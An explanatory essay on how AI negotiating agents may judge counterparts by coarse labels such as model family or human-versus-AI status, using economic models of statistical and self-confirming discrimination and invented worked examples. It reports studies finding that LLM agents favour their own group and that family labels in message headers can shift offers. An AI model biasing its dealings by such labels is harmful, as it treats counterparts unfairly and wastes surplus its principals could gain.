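# Coarse profiling by AI negotiators and self-reinforcing hostility

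## What an AI negotiator knows about the other side

An AI negotiator is an AI agent that makes and answers offers for a person or an organisation, its principal. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents acting for 69 employees closed 186 deals over the employees' belongings. The other party, the counterpart, may be a human or another AI, and the negotiator often knows little about it beyond a label, which is a coarse, visible sign of a group to which many counterparts belong. Coarse profiling means forming expectations about a counterpart mainly from its label rather than its own record. This may be a sensible shortcut, but it may also backfire, because a negotiator that is suspicious of every counterpart with a given label gives them all a reason to behave badly.

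An agent might be asked to buy a used espresso machine for a café owner who would pay up to £1,000. When it finds a machine and opens a conversation, all it sees about the other side is the line "seller's agent, model family X". (A model family is a line of language models from one developer, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini.) The buyer's agent must make a first offer with no history of earlier sales, no name it recognises, and no hint of the lowest price the seller would take.

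The agent makes its opening offer when it knows least about the other side, yet that offer is probably one of its most consequential choices. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that the final agreements of agents built on large language models (LLMs) depended heavily on the opening numbers, and much less on how much each side cared about the various terms.

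### Values, types and beliefs

The café's £1,000 is its private value. Suppose the seller's private cost, the lowest price it would accept, is £600. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) describes a set-up in which each AI agent's valuation is private because it sits in that agent's own system prompt, the standing instructions its operator writes for it. The surplus is the value minus the cost, here £400, and the price only decides how the two sides split it. Any price between £600 and £1,000 leaves both at least as well off as no deal. If the talks fail, the whole £400 is lost.

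A counterpart's type is its private characteristics, such as a seller's cost and whether it bargains in good faith. Suppose that a bad-faith seller uses anything the buyer discloses to push the price up. The buying agent can choose between two postures. In an open posture, it makes a moderate offer, say £800, and shares some frank information about budget and timing. In a guarded posture, it makes a hard offer, say £650, shares no information, and is ready to walk away. The figures below are invented to illustrate what the buyer could gain or lose.

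| Buyer's expected gain | Good-faith seller | Bad-faith seller |
|---|---|---|
| Open posture | £200 (deal at £800) | £40 (deal at £960) |
| Guarded posture | £140 (half the talks fail, the rest close at £720) | £130 (half the talks fail, the rest close at £740) |

If *p* is the chance that the seller bargains in bad faith, openness earns the buyer 200 − 160*p* on average and guardedness earns 140 − 10*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 0.4, so the agent should be open below 40% and guarded above it. A good-faith seller who meets a guarded buyer can expect £60 instead of £200, and the joint gain falls from £400 to £200. Hostility here means guarded or punishing conduct like this, which leaves the other side worse off and usually reduces the joint gain.

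Before the first message, the agent can base *p* only on the label. Suppose it starts out believing that 60% of family X's agents and 20% of family Y's bargain in bad faith. It will then open with £650 to a seller from X and £800 to a seller from Y, although it has observed nothing else about either one.

After that, signals arrive. A signal is an observation that is likelier to come from one type than from another. Say the buying agent asks for the machine's service history, and bad-faith sellers decline 80% of the time while good-faith sellers decline 40% of the time (some of them have lost the papers). Bayes' rule gives the new belief once a seller has declined:

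P(bad | declines) = P(declines | bad) × P(bad) ÷ P(declines)

For family X this is 0.8 × 0.6 ÷ (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.48 ÷ 0.64, or 75%. For family Y it is 0.16 ÷ 0.48, or 33%. The same refusal leaves the seller from family X well above the 40% line and the seller from family Y below it. If the seller from family X hands over the papers instead, the belief about it drops from 60% to 33%, and openness becomes the better choice. Evidence about the individual can overturn the label if the agent gets to see it, but a lowball offer is unlikely to encourage a seller to share that evidence.

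Economists developed this kind of model to study hiring. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023) surveys models in which an employer sees a worker's group and an imperfect signal of skill, such as a test score, and combines the signal with a prior belief about the group. Economists solve many of these models for an equilibrium, a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone and the beliefs match what happens. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone in it. If sellers from family X bargain in bad faith because buyers are always guarded with them, and buyers are guarded because those sellers bargain in bad faith, both sides have correct beliefs but are poorer than they could be.

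### The labels an agent may see

An agent may see at least six labels for its counterpart: model family, whether it is a human or an AI, platform, region, customer class and star rating. These labels reach the agent by different routes and are not equally trustworthy.

Model family is perhaps the coarsest thing a negotiator can know about the other side. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found that almost all run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a bad expectation about one family would affect a large share of the market at once. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) points to system prompts, agent names and message headers as places where an agent can see the family, because developers put such details there for configuration, without intending to steer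 behaviour.

A more official source is also available through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google released in April 2025. It lets one agent find and contact another using an Agent Card, a short file that describes the agent. The specification in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* gives the card fields for a name, a description, the provider's organisation, a version and a list of skills, but none for the underlying model or past conduct. A provider could still mention the model in the description. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) explains that a reading agent takes this free text into its context window, the text the model works from, before the two agents have had any dealings. A provider can sign its card cryptographically, which proves who published the card but not that its contents are true. Agent Cards are still rare on the open web, where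 a probe of 36.1 million domains found 310 valid ones.

Labeling bargainers "human" or "AI" can change what they earn even when there is no real difference between them. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people play a game in which three players split 12 points and any two of them could close a deal. Each player's screen marked the opponents as Human or AI, though a person made every decision. When players marked Human faced one opponent with each label, their opening offers averaged 3.33 points to the "Human" and 2.39 to the "AI". In groups with both labels, the players presented as AI earned about 18% less per round. Telling participants that the AI was acting for a human made little difference to the gap, which suggests that people who send an agent to bargain may face a similar disadvantage.

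AI agents also react to this label. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) reports that LLM agents favour their own group, that this bias weakens when they believe the counterpart is human, and that it can return once they are unsure whether the counterpart is human.

An AI negotiator will often be unsure whether the other side is a person or another AI. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing AI status by default for 21 of the 30 agents. Seven publish stable identifiers that a website can check, while six send identifiers like those of an ordinary Chrome browser. Pressure is growing for agents to identify themselves. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that agents should have to tell the platforms they use who they are and whom they act for, since a platform cannot otherwise tell a shopper's agent from an unauthorised scraper.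 Payment firms want something similar for commercial reasons. Under the Trusted Agent Protocol, which Visa (2025) announced with the internet company Cloudflare, an approved agent sends merchants a signed message indicating that it is trusted and intends to buy.

A seller's system can learn a buyer's platform, region and customer class from data that online shopping requests routinely carry. The Universal Commerce Protocol, a shared standard for purchases through agents, requires the buyer's platform to send the address of its profile with every request. Shopify, whose software runs online shops, asks for the same address and, on some requests, for the buyer's IP address, which usually reveals a rough location. The Universal Commerce Protocol's *Schema Reference* (2026) also defines a "context" field for details that affect price, availability and eligibility, such as student discounts. It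 provides for coarse details to be sent early and finer ones later, so a seller's system may base its first assessment of the buyer on the coarse ones. Later wording adds that the details are not authoritative and should not identify the buyer.

Visa's protocol also includes data on whether the consumer has an account or has dealt with the merchant before. This is the start of an individual record of a counterpart's past conduct, although a merchant could also use it just to sort people into old and new customers.

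A star rating is a borderline case. It is based on the counterpart's own dealings, but it reduces them to one of a few levels that thousands of others share, and a four-star rating doesn't show whether the counterpart lost the fifth star for a late delivery or a lie.

An agent may rely on such thin information partly because it has nothing better. Two agents that have never met, and may never meet again, have no shared history, and an £800 purchase hardly justifies the time needed to check a stranger's past. The other reason is specific to language models. An LLM agent conditions its output on whatever text it is given, so a family name in a message header can affect an offer even if no designer wanted it to. The protocols offer no guidance on this. Albayaydh and Zhao observe that A2A covers transport and discovery but not negotiating strategy.

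### How suspicion could confirm itself

A label that lowers one offer costs one seller money. The larger concern is a five-step loop in which the low offer helps produce the evidence for the next low offer.

1. The label changes the expectation. The buying agent reads "model family X" and puts the chance of bad faith at 60% instead of 20%.
2. The expectation changes the posture. The agent offers £650 and withholds the café's budget and timetable.
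3. The counterpart responds to the posture. The seller's agent, which would have answered £800 with a fair counter-offer, now stalls, hides the service history or walks away.
4. The response enters a record. A platform's log, a rating or the buying agent's own memory now contains one more difficult seller from family X, very likely without the £650 offer that came before.
5. Someone applies the record to others with the same label. The next buyer's agent meets a different seller from family X and starts from 65%.

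Any of these links can fail. An agent might read the label and ignore it, or hold a low opinion of family X and still open with £800 because its principal is in a hurry. The third link is the least certain, since a seller facing a hard offer may give way. Guardedness would then benefit the buyer and so could spread, but it would not produce the bad faith the buyer expected. A record that kept the opening offer next to the reply would weaken the fourth link, and the fifth breaks if the next buyer looks up the individual seller.

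The experiment by Godazgar and colleagues bears mainly on the start of the loop. Offers varied with the label, but the players did not know how they appeared to others, each group stayed together for all ten rounds, and the gap in earnings showed no clear trend. The results therefore show no sign of suspicion reinforcing itself. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) offers tentative evidence for the last link. It found that AI agents' favouritism extended to strangers who carried the same group label but had played no part in the agents' shared history.

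### Four reasons for unequal treatment

Economists distinguish several reasons an agent might make an unequal offer, and the offer alone does not show which one applies. The agent may offer less to family X out of dislike, which Gary Becker modelled in 1957 as employers' distaste for hiring members of a group, however productive those workers are. It may be responding to a true group difference, either in the averages or in how reliable the signals about members are. This is called Phelps-type discrimination, after Edmund Phelps's 1972 model. The agent may also hold a false belief, such as a wrong figure for the group's average, which Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg included in a 2019 model. Finally, the expectation may be self-confirming. The groups start out alike, but each comes to behave as others expect because the expectation makes that behaviour worthwhile. This is called Arrow-type discrimination,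 after Kenneth Arrow's work in the early 1970s, and it is the only one of the four that requires the whole feedback loop.

Real cases are hard to sort into these four categories. Every player in the bargaining game was a person, including those labeled as AI, so differences in skill or aims between humans and machines cannot explain the 18%. Even so, Godazgar and colleagues could not determine how much the low offers reflected expectations about how an AI would bargain and how much they reflected a feeling that an AI deserves less.

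It is harder to tell a true group difference from a self-confirming expectation. In either case, a buyer who checks the sales log will find that family X bargains in bad faith more often than family Y, and will conclude that £650 was the right opening offer. To tell the two apart, somebody would have to hide the label from buyers, or persuade them to open at £800 for a while, and see whether family X's agents behaved as before.

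## Theory: judging individuals by group averages

When two groups really do differ, a negotiator that treats their members differently may be making its best guess about each one. *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972) put this idea into equations about hiring. It opens with a traveller in a strange town who discriminates against the hotel by always eating elsewhere without first comparing the options. The hotel's dinner would sometimes have been better, but the rule makes sense if checking is enough trouble and the hotel is probably worse at least half the time. Phelps argued that an employer with no dislike of Black or female applicants might similarly use race or sex in place of facts that cost too much to collect.

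### Phelps's estimate

The employer wants to know an applicant's true quality, *q*, but sees only a signal, *y*, such as a test score. The signal equals the quality plus random noise:

*y* = *q* + *u*

The noise, *u*, averages zero and has nothing to do with quality, and both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The employer also knows *m*, the average quality in the applicant's group. Its best estimate of this applicant is a weighted average of the signal and the group mean:

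estimate = *w* × *y* + (1 − *w*) × *m*, where *w* = var(*q*) ÷ (var(*q*) + var(*u*))

Here var is the variance, which measures how widely values spread around their average. If the test has no noise, *w* is 1 and the group is irrelevant. If the test is almost all noise, *w* is close to 0 and every applicant is rated close to the group's average. The label therefore matters most when evidence about the individual is weakest, which is usually the case when an AI negotiator makes its opening offer. An LLM agent does not compute this formula, and only experiments can show how heavily it weighs a label.

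Suppose a buying agent rates sellers' reliability out of 100, using each seller's first reply as the signal. True reliability has a variance of 100 within every group. The noise in the signal has a variance of 100 in the first two rows of the table and 300 in the third. The figures are invented.

| Seller's group | Group mean | Weight on the signal | Estimate if the signal is 80 | Estimate if the signal is 40 |
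|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 60 | 1/2 | 70 | 50 |
| Lower mean | 50 | 1/2 | 65 | 45 |
| Noisier signals | 60 | 1/4 | 65 | 55 |

A lower mean reduces the estimate for every seller in the group by five points, whatever the signal. Noisier signals pull all the estimates towards 60, so sellers get too little credit for a good impression and too little blame for a bad one.

Phelps also considered a group whose true quality varies more widely. That raises *w*, so a good score counts for more, and above some score the employer rates members of this group higher than others with the same score. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, found this case unconvincing as an account of race in the United States. They cited evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for white students,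 which suggests more noise and a lower *w*.

### Unfair to individuals or to the group

Aigner and Cain went further and denied that Phelps had described economic discrimination. They defined it as unequal average pay for groups of equal average ability. By that definition, the group with noisier signals isn't discriminated against, because its average estimate is still 60 and its low scorers gain what its high scorers lose. Nor is the group with the lower mean, since its lower pay matches its lower average productivity.

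Onuchic distinguishes individual-level discrimination, where two people with the same signal are treated differently, from group-level discrimination, where the group averages differ. If pay rises in a straight line with the estimate, noise alone can't produce a gap between group averages, because correct estimates average out to the true mean. But a reliable seller in the noisy group still loses five points under either definition. Phelps wrote that discrimination does its victims no less damage when it is statistical.

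Whole groups can lose when the payoff stops being a straight line. Aigner and Cain's first example is an employer who dislikes risk and so subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

value to the employer = estimate − *k* × var(*q* given *y*)

The last term is the uncertainty that remains after the employer has seen the signal, which equals var(*q*) × (1 − *w*). In the table above, it is 50 for the comparison group and 75 for the group with noisier signals. If *k* is 0.1, the penalties are 5 and 7.5, so the employer now values the noisy group 2.5 points less on average, although its members are just as reliable.

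Aigner and Cain doubted that this penalty could be large. They wanted to explain pay gaps of perhaps 10 to 30% among workers with the same years of schooling, which seemed too large to attribute to caution. They argued that large firms can absorb a few bad hires, that the employers least worried about risk will bid up the undervalued group's wages, and that a big penalty would make it profitable to design a better test. The first argument applies with some force to an agent that closes thousands of small deals for a retailer, but with less force to one selling its principal's only house.

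A hiring cutoff can harm a group more than an employer's caution does. Aigner and Cain describe an employer who hires only from the top of the range. In their extreme case, the employer's test is perfect for one group and worthless for the other, so every member of the second group gets an average estimate. If the employer needs workers who are better than average, it hires half of the first group and nobody from the second, though the two groups are equally able.

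Competition among candidates has a similar effect. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) describes a model by Cornell and Welch in which many applicants compete for a few jobs and one group can send employers more signals. Employers' highest estimates tend to go to members of that group, and as the number of applicants per job grows, the probability that they take every job approaches one. A buying agent that collects fifty quotes and pursues only the most promising seller is in much the same position as these employers.

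### A seller with two prices

Bargaining also has cutoffs. Suppose a selling agent offers an item that costs its principal 40. Some buyers value the item at 100 and the others at 60. The agent can't tell them apart, and it names one final price. If it asks 60, everybody buys and it earns 20. If it asks 100, only the high-value buyers accept, and it earns 60*p* on average, where *p* is now the share of high-value buyers. Asking 100 earns more on average when 60*p* exceeds 20, that is, when *p* is above 1/3.

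Suppose the agent now meets buyers from two groups, where the shares of high-value buyers are 0.3 and 0.4. The amounts in the table are averages per buyer.

| | Group with *p* = 0.3 | Group with *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's best price | 60 | 100 |
| Buyers who trade | 100% | 40% |
| Seller's gain | 20 | 24 |
| Buyers' gain | 12 | 0 |
| Surplus available | 32 | 36 |
| Surplus lost | 0 | 12 |

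A difference of ten percentage points between the groups leads to a price difference of 40. In the second group, 60% of the buyers walk away from deals that would each have created a surplus of 20, so a third of the available surplus is lost. By asking 100 instead of 60, the agent gains only 4 per buyer on average, while the buyers lose an average of 16. The low-value buyers in the first group all get the item, although they are exactly like the low-value buyers in the second.

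The example assumes a single final offer. If the seller could offer a price of 60 later, some of the lost deals would go through, but high-value buyers would then have a reason to wait.

Noise also matters when the groups have the same mix of buyers. Let *p* be 0.4 in both, and let the agent see whether each buyer asks for express delivery. In family Y, 80% of high-value buyers and 20% of low-value buyers ask for it. In family X, the buyers' agents ask for it by default, so the request reveals nothing. When a buyer from family Y does not ask, the chance that it has the high value falls to 0.08 ÷ 0.56, or 14%, and the seller drops its price to 60. Most of family Y's low-value buyers therefore get a deal, and the expected loss of surplus is 2.4. Buyers from family X always face a price of 100, so the loss stays at 12.

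Poor information about a group can sometimes help its members. If *p* were 0.3 in both families, the seller would ask 60 of every buyer from family X, but 100 of buyers from family Y who asked for express delivery. When the seller cannot tell buyers apart, it sets the price by the group average, which hurts those buyers if *p* is above one-third and helps them if it is below.

*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (Patty and Penn, 2022) gives a hiring example with the same structure. Half of the men and half of the women are qualified, and an employer hires anyone whose chance of being qualified is at least two-thirds. A man with a good test result has an 80% chance of being qualified, but a woman with the same result has only a 60% chance, because the test is less accurate for women. The employer therefore hires every man with a good result and no women, although it applies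 the same cutoff to both.

### Different information is enough

In these examples, one group's signals are clearly better than the other's. Chambers and Echenique (2018), in *A Characterization of "Phelpsian" Statistical Discrimination*, prove that group averages can differ even when the signals can't be ranked this way. In their model, a firm looks at a worker's signal, assigns the worker to the task with the highest expected revenue, and pays that expected revenue as the wage.

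Their example has three kinds of worker, equally common in groups A and B. The first task yields 1 from a worker of the first kind and 0 from the others. The second task yields 0 from the first kind, 0.5 from the second and 3 from the third. Signals from group A identify the first kind of worker but don't distinguish the second from the third, while signals from group B identify the third kind but don't distinguish the first from the second.

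In group A, the firm puts the first kind of worker on the first task at a wage of 1 and everybody else on the second at 1.75, for an average of 1.5. In group B, the third kind earns 3, and the firm puts the other two kinds, which it can't tell apart, on the first task at 0.5 per worker, for an average of 1.33. The two groups have the same skills, and each set of signals identifies one kind of worker out of three, but the firm's tasks happen to suit what it can see about group A. If the first and third kinds swapped their yields on both tasks, group B would have the higher average by the same margin.

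Chambers and Echenique's general result is that discrimination between groups is impossible only if each mix of skills can arise from just one pattern of signals. Equivalently, discrimination is impossible only if, for any set of tasks, each skill can be given a fixed value, regardless of the signal, so that every worker's wage equals the expected value of his or her skills.

These are demanding conditions. Onuchic reports that Escudé and co-authors interpret the result to mean that any two distinct populations with the same skills will face unequal average pay under some set of tasks. But the theorem does not show that the gap must be large or that it will appear with the tasks a real firm has. A negotiator's possible offers correspond to the firm's tasks, so adding or removing an offer could change which group does worse.

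### Why profiles are coarse

Phelps's employer combines the label with everything it knows about the individual. Fryer and Jackson (2008), in *A Categorical Model of Cognition and Biased Decision Making*, explain how a decision maker might discard some of that knowledge. Their decision maker sorts past experiences into a limited number of categories, keeps an average for each, and judges a newcomer by the average of the closest category. The best sorting keeps the experiences within each category as similar as possible.

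In the main example, an employer has dealt with 90 white workers and 10 Black workers, half of each group highly skilled, and can use only three categories to sort them. The best sorting puts skilled white workers in one category, unskilled white workers in another, and all ten Black workers in the third. This makes the total distance between workers and their category averages 5. The total would be 9 if the employer separated skilled workers by race and put all the unskilled workers together. A skilled Black worker therefore gets an average rating, even though the employer can see the worker's skill perfectly.

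More experience doesn't necessarily help. If the employer meets ten times as many workers in the same proportions, the best sorting stays the same, and only an extra category would refine it. Fryer and Jackson give an example in which meeting more members of one group makes predictions about that group worse, because the additional members shift the boundaries between categories.

They cite studies in which employers responded less often to résumés with distinctively Black names, and the gap was wider among better-qualified applicants. They say their model predicts this pattern. Noisier signals in Phelps's model would also widen the gap among better-qualified applicants, so these studies fit both explanations.

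An LLM agent may have plenty of room to store past encounters, so the explanation based on limited memory fits it poorly. Another of Fryer and Jackson's examples is closer. An advertiser can see every attribute of its customers but can afford only three advertisements, so it has to divide eight types of customer into three audiences. A negotiator with only an open and a guarded posture is similarly restricted, however much it knows. The advertiser's best division ignores race completely, though, because so few customers belong to the minority. A negotiator with few categories must group counterparts together, but it need not group them by the most visible label.

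### When the belief is false

The seller in the pricing example knew the true share of high-value buyers in each group. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) studies decision makers who use group averages in the same way but are wrong about the averages. Some errors come from stereotypes that exaggerate real differences. Others come from missing information. For example, an employer may know the averages for two populations but not know that the stronger members of one are more likely to apply.

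Suppose the selling agent thinks that *p* is 0.4 when it is really 0.3. It asks 100 and earns 18 per buyer instead of 20. The buyers lose 12, and 14 of the 32 in available surplus is lost. The mistake costs the agent's own principal only 2 per buyer, so the principal may not notice it.

Aigner and Cain expected competition to remove such mistakes, because employers who judge workers correctly will expand at the expense of those who don't. But they allowed that a mistake can survive if all current and potential employers share it. This exception could matter for AI negotiators, since almost all of the prominent agents that Staufer and colleagues documented run on three model families and might make the same mistakes.

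A negotiator can correct a false belief through experience only if its own choices produce evidence that the belief is wrong. An agent that wrongly asks 100 can count refusals and discover that 70% of buyers turn it down instead of the expected 60%. If it asks 60 when it should ask 100, everyone accepts and it learns nothing about their values. An agent that refuses to deal with a group also learns nothing. Bohren and colleagues note that even a decision maker who updates beliefs perfectly may stay wrong if learning more would require costly hires.

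Their experiment shows that an observer can easily mistake a false belief for dislike. Participants acting as employers saw profiles of 20 people who had answered a set of questions, and named the highest wage they would pay each one. The profiles gave nationality, gender, age and details such as favourite drinks, but not how well each person had done. Employers offered less to Americans than to Indians, although the two groups had done equally well. Most of the gap arose because the employers believed that Americans had done much worse. An observer who assumed that the employers knew the true results would have to conclude that they disliked Americans.

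The experimenters then gave the employers the true group averages and asked for offers to ten more workers. The offers moved in the direction the correction implied, which is hard to explain if the stated beliefs were only a cover for dislike. Bohren and colleagues reviewed research on discrimination in ten economics journals from 1990 to 2018 and found that fewer than 7% of the papers included inaccurate beliefs in their analysis.

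### Types that never change

These models treat a counterpart's type as fixed, whether the agent's beliefs about it are true or false. A buyer who values the item at 60 still values it at 60 after hearing a price of 100. In the pricing example, the share of high-value buyers in the second group would stay at 40% whether the selling agent ignored labels or charged that group high prices for years. Phelps-type discrimination can therefore explain unequal treatment and lost deals, but not how an agent's suspicion could cause the conduct the agent expects.

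Phelps remarked in passing that prejudice might cause the disadvantage that employers later observe, which would make discrimination self-perpetuating, but he did not include this process in his equations.

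## Theory: expectations that bring about what they predict

Suspicion can cause bad conduct only if a counterpart's type is partly its own choice. Lundberg and Startz added such a choice to Phelps's model in 1983. In their version, which Fang and Moro set out, workers decide how much to invest in their skills before they look for a job, and employers judge them as in Phelps's model. If a worker's quality rises by one unit, the employer's estimate rises only by *w*, the weight on the signal. In the earlier example, that weight was half as large for the group with noisier signals, so its members would get half the reward for any improvement. With the costs that Lundberg and Startz assume, they invest half as much and end up less skilled, although they started with the same abilities as the other group.

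This model still starts from a difference between the groups, in that employers can read one group's signals better than the other's. Kenneth Arrow had already argued in 1973 that two groups can end up different even if they start out the same.

### Arrow's argument

According to Fang and Moro, Arrow's argument requires that employers can see a worker's race at no cost, must pay to find out whether the worker is skilled, and hold some prior belief about how common skill is in each group.

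Suppose that a check costs *r* per worker, that a skilled worker produces *f*, and that a share *b* of the group is skilled. The firm pays for every check but profits only from the workers who turn out to be skilled. Competition pushes its profit down to zero:

*r* = *b* × (*f* − wage), so wage = *f* − *r* ÷ *b*

A low *b* reduces the wage because each skilled worker must cover the cost of more failed checks. In an invented example, *f* = 10, *r* = 2 and unskilled work pays 3. If 80% of a group is skilled, its skilled workers earn 7.5, so training brings them an extra 4.5. If only 40% is skilled, they earn 5 and training brings an extra 2. In both groups, training costs at most 2 for 40% of workers and at most 4.5 for 80%. Employers' expectations therefore come true, since 80% of workers train if employers expect 80% to be skilled, and only 40% train if they expect 40%.

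Fang and Moro point out a flaw in the set-up. An unskilled worker who takes a skilled job earns nothing once the firm has checked, so unskilled workers should not apply. But if only skilled workers apply, the firm has no use for the group average.

### Coate and Loury's model

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, avoid this problem by fixing the wages. Everyone on the same task earns the same, so a group can lose out only on assignment to the better task. They did this partly because unequal pay for the same work is illegal and fairly easy to detect, while unequal promotion is more subtle. Differences in a negotiator's posture are also hard to detect, since a seller who receives a hard offer doesn't see what other sellers were offered.

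Workers first decide whether to make an investment, such as studying or developing good work habits, that qualifies them for a demanding task. The cost varies from person to person but has the same distribution in both groups. Workers then meet employers at random. As in Phelps's model, an employer sees each worker's group and a noisy signal, but not whether the worker invested. Every worker wants the demanding task. An employer gains by giving it to a qualified worker and loses by giving it to an unqualified one.

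The argument then runs in a circle:

1. Employers believe that a share *b* of the group has invested.
2. They combine this belief with each worker's signal, using Bayes' rule, and set a standard *s*, the lowest signal that earns a worker the task. The higher *b* is, the lower the standard.
3. The standard creates an incentive to invest, *I*(*s*). It equals the value of the task to a worker, multiplied by the difference between a qualified and an unqualified worker's chance of meeting the standard.
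4. Workers invest if their cost is no more than *I*(*s*). *G*(*I*) stands for the share of workers whose cost is that low.

The belief is correct if the share in the last step equals the share in the first:

*b* = *G*(*I*(*s*(*b*)))

An equation like this, in which a value has to reproduce itself, is called a fixed-point condition. It can have several solutions because the incentive to invest is strongest when employers set a moderate standard. If they give the task to everybody or to nobody, workers have no reason to invest, because being qualified doesn't affect whether they get it.

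Coate and Loury prove that at least two solutions above zero exist if, at some standard, the share of workers who would invest is larger than the share employers would have to expect to invest in order to choose that standard. This always happens if the task is valuable enough to workers, or if the employer's gain from a qualified worker is large enough relative to the loss from an unqualified one. When two groups settle at different solutions, employers treat them differently, and their beliefs about each group are correct.

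### Two identical families of sellers

In the espresso machine example, being open gained the buying agent £60 with a good-faith seller and lost it £90 with a bad-faith one. In units of £30, that is a gain of 2 and a loss of 3, so the agent should be open only if it thinks the chance of good faith is at least 0.6.

Now suppose that good faith requires a seller to prepare before meeting any buyer, by finding the service history, having the machine inspected and instructing its agent not to bluff. This preparation costs nothing or brings a net gain for 20% of sellers, perhaps because they keep their papers in order anyway. It costs more than 0 but at most 4 for another 50%, and more than 4 for the remaining 30%. An open reception is worth 10 to any seller. The buying agent can run a background check, which comes back "clean" for 80% of good-faith sellers and 40% of bad-faith sellers. All these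 figures are the same for families X and Y.

| | Family Y | Family X |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sellers the buyer believes to be in good faith | 70% | 20% |
| Chance of good faith after a clean check | 82% | 33% |
| Chance of good faith after any other result | 44% | 8% |
| Buyer's posture | Open after a clean check | Always guarded |
| What a seller gains by preparing | 10 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 4 | 0 |
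| Share of sellers who prepare | 70% | 20% |

With family Y, a clean check raises the buyer's belief above 0.6, so the buyer is open with the seller. Preparing raises the chance of a clean check by 40 percentage points, which is worth 4, and 70% of sellers find that worth the cost. With family X, even a clean check leaves the belief at one-third, so the buyer is guarded whatever the check shows. Preparing gains a seller nothing, and only the 20% who prepare at no cost do so. Both beliefs are correct, but the buyer offers a good-faith seller with a clean check £800 if the seller is labelled Y and £650 if the seller is labelled X.

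Both the buyer and the sellers do worse when the sellers are from family X. Compared with being guarded throughout, the buyer gains 0.76 per seller from family Y, or about £23, and nothing from family X. A seller from family Y can expect 8 minus its cost of preparing if it prepares, and 4 if it doesn't. A seller from family X gets neither. Whatever its cost of preparing, a seller is at least 4 better off in family Y. Coate and Loury prove that the same holds throughout their model, where the more optimistic of two self-consistent beliefs about a group is better for both workers and employers.

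The starting belief decides which outcome a family reaches. The buyer is open after a clean check if it believes that at least 43% of the family is in good faith. If buyers start at 50% and sellers respond to the treatment they expect, 70% of sellers will prepare and the belief will rise to 70%. If buyers start at 40%, only 20% will prepare. A ten-point difference in the starting belief therefore leads to a lasting fifty-point difference in the share of sellers who prepare. That share also falls to 20% if the belief is above 82%, because the buyer is then open even with sellers whose check isn't clean, and preparing gains them nothing.

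The unequal treatment may show up only in doubtful cases. In Coate and Loury's example, a test has three possible results. A pass proves that a worker is qualified, a fail proves that the worker is not, and either kind of worker can get an unclear result. Employers treat both groups the same after a pass or a fail, but after an unclear result they give only one group the benefit of the doubt. For some combinations of costs and payoffs, this is enough to keep the groups investing at different rates.

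None of this explains why family X rather than family Y has the bad reputation. Fang and Moro note that models of this kind explain how inequality persists but not how it began, which they attribute to history. For an AI model family, that history might be a few badly behaved early releases, or just a rumour.

### Why the pattern is hard to break

Coate and Loury warn that an observer may blame a group's inherent limits for a difference that employers' behaviour produced. But the pattern doesn't depend on this mistake. Even if all employers understood what was happening, no single employer could change it, because workers invest before they know which employer they will meet.

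In the example, a small buyer who is open with family X's clean sellers would lose an average of 1.33 (£40) on each, and would not noticeably change how many sellers prepare. A large group of buyers could succeed. If the costs of the middle 50% of sellers are spread evenly between 0 and 4, buyers handling about 46% of the market would have to become open after a clean check for the policy to break even.

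Coate and Loury allow for an exception where workers invest after joining a firm, for example by learning how it operates. The employer's own standards then affect workers' incentives, and an employer who understood this would experiment with different standards to test its beliefs. Coate and Loury leave open whether competition would eventually remove the bad equilibrium if employers started with different beliefs and workers could choose which employers to approach.

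Coate and Loury also consider forcing employers to change. A rule that workers with equal signals must get equal treatment would give both groups the same incentives, but a regulator could enforce it only by seeing everything the employer saw. So they study a cruder rule requiring employers to assign both groups to the demanding task at the same rate. This sometimes works, but it fails when employers meet the target by lowering the standard so far that the disadvantaged group no longer needs to invest, which they call a patronizing equilibrium.

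Both outcomes are possible in the espresso example. Buyers are open with 68% of family Y's sellers. Suppose a platform requires the same rate for family X. Because family X supplies only a tenth of all sellers, buyers do best to leave their treatment of family Y unchanged. They then have to be open with every clean seller from family X, who make up 48% of the family, and with about 38% of the rest. A poor check now matters less, so a seller gains only about 2.5, rather than 4, by preparing. If the cost of preparing for the middle 50% of sellers is spread evenly between 0 and 4, the share who prepare still rises to 51%. Buyers then need to make fewer exceptions for sellers with poor checks, and the share climbs towards 70%. If those costs all lie between 3 and 4, no additional seller prepares, and buyers still believe, correctly, that only 20% of family X is in good faith.

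### When one group gains from another's bad equilibrium

Family Y would lose nothing if family X also reached 70%, because the buyer deals with each seller separately. In *A general equilibrium model of statistical discrimination*, Moro and Norman (2004) consider this a weakness of the earlier models. If the favoured group had nothing to lose, laws that kept other groups out of good jobs, as in apartheid South Africa, would have been irrational.

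In this model, firms need both complex and simple work, and competition sets wages. When more members of one group qualify for complex work, the supply of workers who can do it rises, so it pays less and simple work pays more. Members of the other group then have less reason to qualify. This pushes the two groups to specialise, even though they start out identical.

Moro and Norman give an example with two groups of equal size. If firms treat the groups alike, 27% of each group invests, and the average payoff after costs is 0.320. In another equilibrium, 55% of the first group and 10% of the second invest, and firms give the second group only simple work. The average payoff is then 0.416 in the first group and 0.309 in the second. Compared with equal treatment, every member of the first group gains and every member of the second loses.

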